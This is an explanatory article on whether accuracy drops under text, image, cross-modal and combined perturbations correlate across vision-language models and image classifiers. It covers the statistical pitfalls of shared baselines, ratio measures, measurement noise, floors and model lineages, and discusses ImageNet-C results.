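# Do robustness drops under different perturbation families correlate across models, and what can a single robustness score tell you?

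## Perturbation families, accuracy drops and the case for one score

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps working when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Researchers measure it with perturbations, which are changes to a test input that are meant to preserve the correct answer, or at least to leave the task solvable. Examples include a typo in a question and blur in a photograph. One benchmark may contain dozens of perturbations, and a reader choosing between models would much prefer a single number. Whether a single number makes sense depends on whether the models that lose the most accuracy to typos also lose the most to blur, misleading captions and other perturbations.

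### One question, altered four ways

*MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset for vision-language models, which take an image and a text together and reply in text. One item pairs a painting with the question "What color is the flag flying from the mast?" The options are white, pink, yellow and blue, and the flag is pink. The table shows this item altered in four ways, with wordings made up for illustration.

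| Perturbation family | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Text | The painting, and "What is the colour of the flag on the mast?" |
| Image | A blurred copy of the painting, and the original question |
| Cross-modal | The painting and the original question, plus a caption: "A blue flag flies from the mast" |
| Combined | A blurred copy of the painting, and the reworded question |

Pink stays the correct answer throughout, but in the caption case "blue" is also defensible if nobody tells the model whether the question is about the painting or the caption. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) deals with this by explicitly asking the model to report either the image or the caption.

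Misleading captions can be written in different ways. The instructions in *CLASH* (2025) require a plausible change to exactly one object or attribute, so a red car may become a blue car but not a flying car. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) distinguishes conflicts over which objects are present, over their attributes (as with the blue flag) and over how they relate to one another. The caption that Zhou and colleagues actually attach to the flag question describes scenes from Greek mythology on the walls of a ballroom and never mentions the flag's colour, so it contradicts nothing. They rightly separate this case from contradiction, because a contradicting caption tests which source the model follows, whereas an irrelevant one tests whether the model loses an answer it had.

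Two perturbations together can also cause an error that neither causes alone. In an example from *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, correctly answers "Black" when the image is slightly blurry, and again when the question contains the kind of character errors that text-scanning software makes. With both changes, it answers "Brown".

These four families are a convention, and papers define them differently. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) uses "cross-modal" for failures that appear only when image and text change together, which belong under "combined" in the table above. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses seven image edits, five text edits and three cross-modal edits, where "cross-modal" means a problem in how the question fits the image, such as an ambiguous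 reference or too little visual evidence. Some of its text edits make the question invalid, so they are not perturbations in the sense used here. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has an "image-text" category for changes to both at once, and it leaves distracting text out of its vision-language tests on the grounds that such text changes the question's meaning.

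The label "text" also covers different perturbations in different papers. Wan and Wang edit only the surface of a question (typos, neighbouring-key errors, scanning errors, spacing and capitals) and leave negations, numbers and question words unchanged. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) ranges from mistyped characters to changes of style and translation into another language and back. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) uses equivalent phrasings and translated questions. So a correlation between "text" and "image" robustness may concern spelling and blur in one paper, and paraphrase and a shift of a few pixels in another, and these are different findings even if the papers use the same labels.

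### Accuracy drops

Write C for clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test questions that a model answers correctly, and A_f for its accuracy under perturbation family f. The drop is

D_f = C − A_f,

in percentage points, and the relative drop is D_f / C.

For example, Wan and Wang report that Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on 1,500 questions fell from 71.47% on clean inputs to 69.38% with one channel (image or text) altered and 67.28% with both altered. These are drops of 2.09 and 4.19 points, or 2.9% and 5.9% of clean accuracy.

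The choice between drop and relative drop can change which model looks more robust. A model that falls from 80% to 74% accuracy loses 6 points, or 7.5% of its original accuracy, while one that falls from 50% to 45% loses 5 points, or 10%. Both measures are valid, but correlations computed with one may not match those computed with the other.

Papers report the relative drop under different names and in different directions. Qiu and colleagues call it the MultiModal Impact score. *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2022) subtracts it from 1 and calls the result relative robustness, so higher is better. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) measures degradation with PDR, where higher is worse. The direction matters when reading correlations, because two drops that rise together will correlate negatively if only one is converted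 into a robustness score.

Other published measures look like accuracy drops but count something else. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 clean questions correctly. A perturbation makes 6 of those answers wrong, corrects 2 wrong ones, and changes 5 other wrong answers to different wrong answers. Accuracy falls to 66%, a drop of 4 points and a relative drop of 5.7%. Zhou and colleagues count only the 6 answers that became wrong, as a share of the 70 that were originally right, which gives 8.6%. For visual questions, Huang and colleagues report the share of answers that stay the same, which is 87% here and would be 100% for a model that always gives the same wrong answer.

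### Three correlations on five invented models

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no such tendency) to +1. The five models below are invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. All entries are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Text drop | Image drop | Text drop expected from clean accuracy | Image drop expected from clean accuracy |
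|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 75 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 70 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 65 | 13 | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| 5 | 60 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 16 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points fall on a straight line. To compute it, we multiply each model's difference from the average text drop (8) by its difference from the average image drop (10), then add up the products. Models 1 and 2 are below average on both drops and models 4 and 5 are above average on both, so their products are positive. Only model 3's is negative. The total is 94. To put this on a scale from −1 to +1, we divide it by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. That square root is 106, so r = 94/106, or about 0.89.

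Spearman's rho is the same calculation done on ranks. Models 1 and 2 trade places when the models are ordered by image drop instead of text drop, and so do models 4 and 5, which gives a rho of 0.80. Rho depends only on order, so making the largest value even larger doesn't change it. If model 5 had an image drop of 16, rho would be 0.90. Raising that drop to 40 would leave rho at 0.90 but lower r from 0.92 to 0.83.

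In the table, models with lower clean accuracy also lose more under both families. Partial correlation removes this effect. One straight line predicts the text drop from clean accuracy and another predicts the image drop; the last two columns hold the predictions. Subtracting them from the actual drops leaves +2, −2, −2, +2 and 0 for text and 0, −2, +2, +2 and −2 for images. These remainders have a correlation of 0.25, so clean accuracy accounts for most of the original 0.89.

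The partial correlation measures whether, among models with equal clean accuracy, those more fragile to rewording also tend to be more fragile to blur. This is narrower than what r measures, so the partial correlation isn't simply a better version of it. For a buyer who wants to know which model will hold up best, the plain correlation may be enough, whatever causes it. Someone who believes robustness is a trait separate from general ability needs the partial correlation, and even that doesn't rule out other explanations, such as shared model lineage.

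Five models are also very few. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around that r of 0.89 runs from about 0.02 to 0.99.

### Models or test items

Each data point in the table was one model, so the correlation is an across-model correlation. It measures whether a model that is more fragile than another under typos also tends to be more fragile under blur. A researcher can also fix the model and let each data point be one test question. This gives an item-level correlation, which measures whether the questions on which typos break the model's answer also tend to be the ones on which blur breaks it.

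A model can show the same accuracy drops under two perturbations whether the item-level correlation between them is +1, 0 or −1. Suppose a model answers four clean questions correctly, and under blur still gets the first two right but the last two wrong. If it gets the same two right under typos, the item-level correlation is +1. If it gets the first and third right, a pattern Wan and Wang use in a small example, the correlation is 0. If it gets the last two right, the correlation is −1. In all three cases the model's accuracy drops by 50 points under each perturbation, so its row in a table of models would look the same.

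The reverse can also happen. Models may only just be able to answer a question about tiny print in a corner of the image, so that any perturbation makes all of them fail. Such questions produce a strong item-level correlation between perturbation families within each model, but they don't show which models are more fragile.

Some published correlations are computed over units other than models or items. Zhou and colleagues compute one Pearson coefficient over seven models and another over 70 combinations of model, image domain and modality. *AgentPerturb* (2026), a study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over several steps), correlates twelve perturbation families over pairs of one model and one task. It uses a partial Spearman correlation, which ranks the changes in performance, removes from the ranks what clean score and model identity predict, and correlates the rest. Removing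 model identity takes away each model's average fragility. The remaining correlation therefore mostly reflects whether the same tasks are affected under both families, and cannot be used to judge whether a model that is fragile overall under one family is fragile overall under another.

Justifying a score that ranks models requires knowing how accuracy drops under different perturbation families correlate across models. Item-level results cannot replace that correlation, though they are useful for other purposes, such as deciding which tests to run on which questions.

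### The argument for a single score

The practical attraction is obvious. Wan and Wang's full test runs every question in 441 versions, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) has 133 configurations of image corruption. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* mentions an evaluation suite that supports 224 multimodal models. Nobody will read a table of that size, and few can afford to fill it. If the families all tell the same story, a handful of them would do, and one averaged column could replace the rest. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

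1. Drops under different perturbation families correlate across models.
2. So the families measure one underlying trait, the model's robustness.
3. So the average over the families measures that trait.
4. So improving a model's robustness, for instance by training it on one family, will help under all the others.

It helps to write down what "one trait" would mean. Let R be a model's robustness. The claim is that its drop under family f has roughly the form

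D_f = m_f − w_f × R + e_f,

where m_f is how severe the family is for a typical model, w_f is how strongly the family depends on R, and e_f is whatever is peculiar to this model under this family.

The first three steps are statistical claims about the scores of existing models. The claim that drops correlate is an observation that a table of results can settle. The claim of one trait is an interpretation of that observation. It requires w_f to be positive and sizeable for every family, and the peculiarities e_f to be small and unrelated across families. One trait would produce positive correlations, but other things produce them too. If the claim of one trait holds, the claim about the average follows fairly well, since unrelated peculiarities tend to cancel over enough families. If it doesn't hold, the meaning of the average depends on how many blurs and how many captions went into it.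 Weissl and colleagues object that two models with similar aggregate scores may fail for quite different reasons, so they report a profile over image, text and joint changes instead.

Whether training on one perturbation improves robustness to others is a causal question, and correlations among existing models cannot answer it. Suppose a developer trains a model on misspelt questions and its typo drop shrinks. R may have gone up, in which case the drop under blur should shrink too, or only e_f for typos may have gone down, because the model learned to read misspelt words and nothing else. The typo score would be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, the developer would have to train a model on one perturbation and a copy in the same way but without that perturbation, then compare the two under another perturbation that neither saw in training.

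## How drops can correlate without a shared cause

A single robustness trait would make drops correlate, but so would several things unrelated to robustness. In *Co-relations and their Measurement, chiefly from Anthropometric Data* (1888), Galton worked out how to measure correlation and took it as a sign that two quantities share some of their causes. Two accuracy drops can correlate just because both are calculated from the same noisy clean score.

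Here are ten invented models on a test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Their true clean accuracies range from 90% down to 30%, but every model's true drop is 3 points under text perturbations and 5 under image perturbations. Measured scores can differ from true ones because the test has a limited number of questions and a model's answers vary from run to run. Models 5 and 6 have no measurement error. For the other eight, each of the three scores (clean, text-perturbed and image-perturbed) is a point too high or a point too low, and each model has a different one of the eight possible combinations.

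| Model | True clean accuracy | Measured clean | Measured text | Measured image | Text drop | Image drop | Image drop from a second clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 91 | 88 | 86 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 85 | 86 | 81 | 79 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 75 | 74 | 73 | 69 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 70 | 69 | 66 | 66 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 65 | 65 | 62 | 60 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 55 | 55 | 52 | 50 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
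| 7 | 50 | 49 | 46 | 44 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 45 | 44 | 43 | 41 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 35 | 36 | 31 | 31 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 31 | 28 | 24 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

### One clean score, two subtractions

The text drop and the image drop correlate at 0.5, although no model is more fragile than any other. The squared differences from the average add up to 16 in each column, and the products of the paired differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 8/16. Model 2's clean score came out a point too high, which makes both of its drops look bigger, and Model 8's came out a point too low, which makes both of its drops look smaller.

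This is the shared-baseline effect, and the 0.5 is no accident of these numbers. Write e_C, e_T and e_I for the errors in the clean, text and image scores, and d_T and d_I for the true drops. The measured drops are

D_T = d_T + e_C − e_T

D_I = d_I + e_C − e_I.

Since d_T and d_I are the same for all models, only the errors vary. Suppose each error has variance s² and each pair of errors has correlation c. Then

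covariance of D_T and D_I = s² − cs² − cs² + cs² = (1 − c)s²

variance of each drop = s² + s² − 2cs² = 2(1 − c)s²

and dividing one by the other gives 1/2 for any c below 1. In practice c is usually well above zero, because all three scores come from the same questions and an easy batch raises all of them. That makes the drops less noisy, but the noise that remains still correlates at 0.5.

Spearman (1904) gives the example of two people who each get 20% of their income from one common source, so their incomes correlate at 0.20. He adds that a correlation equals the shared proportion only in special cases. The shared baseline is one of these cases. When the errors are independent, half the variance of each measured drop comes from the clean score.

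Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that compare several treatments with one placebo group. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* (Kudenchuk and Hallstrom, 2008) gives the correlation between two such comparisons as 1/(1 + k), where the control group is k times as large as each treatment group. At equal sizes this is 0.5. The paper discusses a heart-failure trial that compared a drug and an implanted defibrillator with the same placebo group. Overall, the defibrillator cut deaths by 23% and the drug had no significant effect on survival. Yet across seven subgroups of patients, the apparent effects of the two treatments correlated at 0.92, well above the roughly 0.55 expected from the shared placebo group alone. Kudenchuk and Hallstrom think some puzzling subgroup results, including the defibrillator's failure to help sicker patients,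 probably came from chance variation among the placebo patients. With only seven subgroups, the evidence is suggestive at best, and they put the probability of a correlation that far above 0.55 at 0.052. But their warning applies to benchmarks too, because people become more confident when two comparisons agree, even if the agreement comes from the shared baseline.

Using partial correlation to adjust for measured clean accuracy leaves the correlation among the ten models at 0.50. Their true accuracies differ by up to 60 points, so you can hardly tell from the measured clean scores which models scored above their true accuracy by chance.

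Giving each drop its own clean score does help. In the last column of the table, the image drop comes from a second clean run with fresh errors, and its correlation with the text drop is zero. But a second run only works if something changes between runs. Li and Ni (2026) point out in *Measured or Real?* that with deterministic scoring, rerunning a prompt gives identical answers. Even when answers vary, a second run on the same questions leaves both drops affected by which questions happened to be selected.

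Splitting the questions solves both problems. The researcher computes the text drop on a random half of the questions and the image drop on the other half, using the clean score from the same half for each drop, then swaps the halves and averages the two correlations. Cell biologists do something similar when they compare the effects of switching genes off, which they measure as differences from untreated control cells. *OCCAM* (2026) and *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) both use disjoint halves of the control cells for this reason.

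Partly separating the baselines may lower the correlation only a little. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* reports simulated trials in which a second treatment started late, so its comparison shared 226 control-group events with the first instead of 264, and the correlation fell only from 0.50 to 0.43. A larger clean sample lowers the correlation more. By the 1/(1 + k) formula, averaging nine independent clean runs reduces it from 0.5 to 0.1, at least for the part of the noise that varies between runs.

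Random halves also fail if both share the same chance error. *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (2026) describes experiments in which descendants of one ancestor cell end up in both halves. Perturbations with no effect still produced correlated halves, and the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.24 as the number of cells grew, because more data averaged out the independent noise and left the shared part. The closest equivalent in a vision benchmark is a set of questions about one image, which should all go into the same half.

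A clean score can also have a systematic error, which splitting or repetition does not remove. *Diversity by Design* (2025) shows that, for cells, a systematic bias in the control makes differences from it correlate strongly even if the perturbations have little else in common. For language models, prompt format is an obvious source of such bias. Li and Ni tested two small open models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, and trailed it by 16.6 points when the prompt contained two. If the clean scores came from one format and the perturbed scores from the other, every drop for one model would shift by about 20 points relative to the other model's.

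### Relative drops share a denominator

Dividing by clean accuracy brings in the baseline a second time. A relative drop equals 1 − A_f/C, so two relative drops correlate exactly as the ratios A_T/C and A_I/C do. Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that two ratios with a common denominator correlate even when all three quantities are independent, and he called this "spurious correlation". Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the approximate size. In the notation used here it is

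r ≈ v_C² / √((v_T² + v_C²)(v_I² + v_C²)),

where each v is a standard deviation divided by its mean. If the three are equal, r is 0.5 again. Yule's illustration is a pile of bones: measure three kinds of bone, group them in threes at random, divide two of the lengths by the third, and the ratios will probably correlate at close to 0.5.

The effect is even stronger for the ten models. Each model's true loss is 3 points for text and 5 points for images, so from model 1 to model 10 the true relative drop rises from 3.3% to 10% for text and from 5.6% to 16.7% for images. Both relative drops are a constant divided by C, so they correlate at exactly 1.

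Relative drops and drops in points can each mislead. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* states the general rule that the misleading measure depends on which one the underlying causes act on directly. If perturbations destroy a share of a model's correct answers, and the shares are unrelated across families, then the relative drops are uncorrelated, but the drops in points correlate because they all depend on C. For most perturbations, nobody knows which measure the causes act on directly, so a correlation that appears under only one measure is weak evidence of a common trait.

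### Noise can also hide a correlation

So far noise has created a correlation. It can weaken a real one too, and both effects fit in one formula. Let the true drops vary across models with variance t² under each family and correlate at ρ, and let the errors be independent with variance s². Define the reliability of a drop, the share of its variance across models that reflects real differences, as

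R = t² / (t² + 2s²).

The expected correlation is roughly Rρ when the drops are computed from separate clean scores. If they share a clean score, it is roughly Rρ + (1 − R)/2, a weighted average of the true correlation ρ and 0.5.

Suppose the true drops have a standard deviation of one point, and so does the error in each score. Then R is 1/3. A true correlation of 0.8 shows up as 0.27 with separate clean scores and as 0.60 with a shared one. A true correlation of zero shows up as 0 with separate scores and 0.33 with a shared one. Unless a paper reports how noisy the drops are, a published r of around 0.5 between drops that share a clean score is compatible with almost any true correlation.

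Drops are much noisier than the scores they come from, because subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real differences between models and combines the errors in both scores. The clean accuracies of the ten models have a standard deviation of about 19 points, so their reliability stays above 99% even with one-point errors.

Testing more models doesn't stop noise from shrinking the observed correlation. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* warns that adding observations doesn't reduce the shrinkage, since each new observation is as noisy as the old ones. Testing each model on more questions does reduce it. The textbook also gives Spearman's correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A researcher can estimate the reliabilities by measuring every drop twice, for instance on two halves of the questions.

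The correction is risky when the reliabilities are low. Li and Ni applied it to two scores of how hard a training image is, computed within each of the 100 classes of an image dataset and averaged over two training runs. Some estimated reliabilities were near or below zero, and in 70 of the 100 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value. They prove that the formula's mean squared error is infinite even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs. Their alternative corrects only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. In simulations with 500 units, this more than halved the error. Model comparisons rarely include close to 500 models, so for most benchmarks I expect it to be more useful to report the uncorrected correlation alongside the two reliabilities.

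### A whole correlates with its parts

Suppose the text drop and the image drop from the second clean run, both in the first table, are the models' true drops, with no measurement error. They are uncorrelated across the ten models. If a combined perturbation lowers each model's score by the sum of its two drops, the combined drops are 8, 10, 6, 8, 8, 8, 10, 4, 8 and 10 points, and they correlate with the text drop at 0.71.

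If two single drops are independent and each has variance v, their sum has variance 2v and its covariance with either drop is v, so r = v/√(v × 2v) = 1/√2, or 0.71. A correlation of about 0.7 between a benchmark's combined drop and each single drop is therefore what we would expect if the two single drops were unrelated.

Aggregate scores have the same problem, because an average contains the family that someone is comparing with it. If k families have equal variance and every pair correlates at r, then one family correlates with the average of all k at

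√((1 + (k − 1)r)/k).

The simple fix is to leave the family out of the average. For four families:

| Correlation between any two families | One family with the average of all four | One family with the average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

These effects compound, even in a benchmark where the models don't differ in robustness and their scores vary only through noise. Measuring every drop from the same clean score makes the drops for any two families correlate at 0.5. Each family's drop then correlates at 0.79 with the average over all families and at 0.61 with the average over the others.

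### Room to fall

On four-option questions, where chance is 25%, a model with 30% clean accuracy can lose about 5 points before it reaches chance, and a model with 90% can lose 65. Stronger models can therefore lose more under every perturbation family, which may make drops under different families correlate across models. A misleading caption can push a model below chance because it pulls answers towards one particular wrong option, but blur mostly can't.

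In the example below, each of the ten models loses 10%, 20% or 30% of its room to drop under each perturbation family. The shares lost for text and for images have a correlation of exactly zero.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Room above chance | Share lost to text | Share lost to images | Text drop | Image drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 65 | 30% | 30% | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 85 | 60 | 10% | 10% | 6 | 6 |
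| 3 | 75 | 50 | 30% | 10% | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 70 | 45 | 10% | 30% | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 65 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 55 | 30 | 20% | 20% | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 50 | 25 | 10% | 10% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 45 | 20 | 30% | 30% | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 35 | 10 | 10% | 30% | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 5 | 30% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The drops correlate at 0.69 across these ten models. Partial correlation is the right tool here. Adjusting for clean accuracy lowers the correlation to 0.31, and in a large set of such models it would be near zero. Dividing each drop by the model's room to fall recovers the unrelated shares exactly, but only because this table has no measurement error. An error of one point in a drop is 1.5% of model 1's room and 20% of model 10's. Leaving out models close to chance is cruder but probably safer.

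Real language models don't always behave like the table, and a model with higher original accuracy doesn't necessarily lose more. *None of the Others* (2025) replaces the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the others" and reports how the resulting drop relates to accuracy on the original questions. On the English version of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the correlation was −0.47, so models with higher original accuracy tended to fall less, though the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

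The correlation between a clean score and a drop has an arithmetic bias. MRC CBU's *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change*, a guide from a British psychology and neuroscience unit, explains that x and x − y share the term x. If x and y have equal variance, the correlation between x and x − y lies between 0 and 0.71. Stroke researchers have argued over the same bias with the opposite sign, because they compute recovery as the later score minus the earlier one. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* gives the standard case, in which unrelated scores produce a correlation of −0.71 between baseline and recovery. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* shows that the value also depends on the ratio of the two variances. A floor changes that ratio by reducing the variance of the perturbed scores. For the MMLU result,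 noise in the clean score biases the correlation towards positive values, so it can't explain the −0.47.

Clean accuracy can make drops under two perturbation families correlate. The drops correlate positively if models with higher clean accuracy fall more under both text and image perturbations, or if they fall less under both.

### Ten models from two lineages

Removing Model 1 from the last table lowers the correlation between the drops from 0.69 to 0.27. Correlation estimates from samples this small are generally imprecise. For r = 0.6, the usual 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89 with ten models and from 0.39 to 0.75 with fifty.

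Even these intervals are too narrow for most model comparisons, because they assume the models are independent. Many benchmarks test several sizes or versions from one developer, which share training data and often components. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image that each question was about, measured how much the outputs of six vision-language models changed, and ranked the questions by this change for each model. The rankings correlated at 0.51 on average for pairs of models from the same family and at 0.37 for pairs from different families. These correlations are across questions, so they show that related models tend to be sensitive to the same questions, but not that their overall drops are similar. In the extreme case, if five of ten models were copies of one original and five were copies of another, the plot would have only two distinct points,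 which a line always fits perfectly.

Differences between lineages can even reverse the sign of the correlation. Suppose the ten models have new drops, with models 1 to 5 forming one lineage and models 6 to 10 another. Models 1 to 5 lose 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 points to text and 10, 11, 9, 7 and 8 points to images. Models 6 to 10 have less room to fall, so each of their drops is six points smaller: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to text and 4, 5, 3, 1 and 2 to images. The correlation is −0.8 within each lineage but +0.67 over all ten models.

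This is Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses a relationship that holds within each of them. Both correlations are correct, but they suit different decisions. A buyer choosing between the two lineages can rely on the positive correlation, since the second lineage loses less under both families. The same correlation would mislead a developer choosing between versions within a lineage, because there the version that loses least under typos tends to lose most under blur.

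*MGSM-Pro* (2026) shows a similar pattern in real data, although with model size in place of a second perturbation family. It changes the names and numbers in maths word problems in several languages. Newer and more capable models were more robust overall, but within Google's Gemma family the drop grew with model size. A study with two or three lineages should therefore report the correlation within each lineage as well as the pooled one, even though five models per lineage will give very wide intervals.

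### Ranking models when r is 0.8

Suppose that a study avoids all of these problems and finds r = 0.8 across many independent models. That is a high correlation by most standards. If the drops follow a joint normal distribution, the share of model pairs that the two families put in opposite orders is

1/2 − arcsin(r)/π,

which is 0.20 for r = 0.8. So about one pair in five swaps places, or 9 of the 45 pairs among ten models. At r = 0.5 it is one in three, and even at r = 0.95 it is one in ten. The pairs that swap are mostly close together to begin with. A text score could thus weed out the most fragile models fairly reliably, and still be a poor guide to which of two leading models copes better with blur.

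With the same r, knowing a model's text drop modestly improves the prediction of its image drop. If image drops have a standard deviation of 5 points across models, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 3 points.

An r of 0.8 doesn't identify its cause either. A trait that accounts for 80% of the variance in both drops would produce it, as in Spearman's example of the two incomes, but so could any of these:

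| What produces the correlation | How it might happen | What should weaken the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Stronger models need fewer clues, so they can spare a word or some sharpness | Comparing models of equal clean accuracy |
| Two separate traits with one origin | The developers who train on misspelt questions also train on blurred images | Comparing models with the same training recipe |
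| One skill that serves both families | A model that can decipher misspelt words also deciphers blurred signs and labels | Removing questions that require reading text in the image |
| The test itself | Both drops use one clean score, or one answer-checking script that fails on long replies | Separate clean scores, or a second script |

*None of the Others* found that newer models tended to have smaller drops, while size predicted little. Newer models differ from older ones in many aspects of data and training, so if developers have worked on two weaknesses over the same years, the two drops will correlate across a set of old and new models even if their causes are separate. This explanation is hard to rule out. Controlling for training recipe would help, but developers seldom publish recipes in enough detail, so distinguishing a shared history from a single trait requires a training intervention.

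## Image classifiers: correlated corruptions, ordinary accuracy and training tests

Much of the early evidence on shared robustness comes from image classifiers, models that assign one label to a photograph. Hundreds of them have been tested on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, so correlations across models can be computed from far more than ten data points. Researchers in this field use "corruptions" to mean image perturbations such as blur and fog.

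### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies fifteen corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

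Each of the fifteen corruptions has five severities, so every photograph appears in 75 altered versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions. They argue that a better score should indicate a general gain in robustness, because the corruptions are diverse and numerous.

To get a single number, they start from error rates. Let E_{s,c} be the model's error rate under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

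CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c}) / (the same sum for AlexNet),

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen CE values. AlexNet, a network from 2012, serves as a yardstick that puts mild and severe corruptions on one scale. If a model's error averages 60% under a corruption where AlexNet's averages 80%, its CE is 75%. Lower is better.

The mCE counts all errors, including those a model would have made on the clean photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative mCE, which first subtracts the clean error from each E_{s,c}, for the model and for AlexNet. What remains is the drop in accuracy, so the relative mCE is the model's drop as a percentage of AlexNet's drop, averaged over corruptions. (This isn't the relative drop D_f / C.) The two scores can disagree:

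| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but it loses slightly more accuracy when going from clean images to corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains between these two networks came mostly from better accuracy in general. That explanation doesn't hold for the other networks in their table. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs, yet it makes fewer on corrupted ones and loses less accuracy to corruption.

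A quick check of their results for seven older networks, all trained only on clean images, gives a correlation of 0.94 between the CE values for Gaussian noise and fog. But clean error correlates with the noise values at 0.91 and with the fog values at 0.99. After controlling for clean error, the partial correlation between noise and fog is 0.74, which is not statistically significant with so few networks. The evidence in 2019 therefore showed that better classifiers did better across corruptions, but left it unclear whether robustness was a separate trait.

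Scores on different ImageNet-C corruptions also agree partly because the benchmark stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with added noise has some compression damage too. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that this slight compression lowers accuracy on several of the corruptions. A network that is less accurate on images with JPEG artefacts will therefore score a little worse on all fifteen corruptions.

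Hendrycks and Dietterich also found a change that improved one kind of robustness but worsened another. Their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, changes an image slightly from frame to frame and measures how stable the model's answers are. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, to the network VGG-19 lowered its mCE from 88.9% to 81.6% but made its answers less stable on ImageNet-P.

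### What remains after accuracy

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined the accuracy problem using 39 models from 12 groups, some trained on ImageNet alone and others on much larger collections. Besides ImageNet-C, the robustness datasets included a re-creation of the ImageNet test set (ImageNetV2), photographs of objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes (ObjectNet), and frames from videos. Unlike ImageNet-C, these datasets contain new images instead of altered copies. Researchers call them natural distribution shifts, so a lower score on them is not strictly a drop under a perturbation.

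Djolonga and colleagues first computed Spearman correlations between the models' accuracies on eight robustness datasets, and all were high. This is expected because they compared accuracies rather than drops in accuracy, and a better classifier tends to be more accurate on every set of photographs.

The paper then removes the part of each robustness score that ordinary accuracy predicts. For each robustness metric, it fits a straight line that predicts a model's score from its ImageNet accuracy, and keeps the residual, which is the model's actual score minus the predicted one. A model with a positive residual on fog does better on fog than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

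They then ran a principal component analysis on the residuals. This method finds the weighted combination of metrics that varies most across models, then the one that varies most among combinations uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If one trait drove all the residuals, the first component would account for most of their variance and the later ones would contain only noise.

Even in pure noise, some component explains the most variance, so a baseline is needed. Djolonga and colleagues created one by shuffling each metric's values across models independently, which removes any relation between metrics, and repeating this 1,000 times. Only the first component of the real data explained significantly more variance than its shuffled counterpart.

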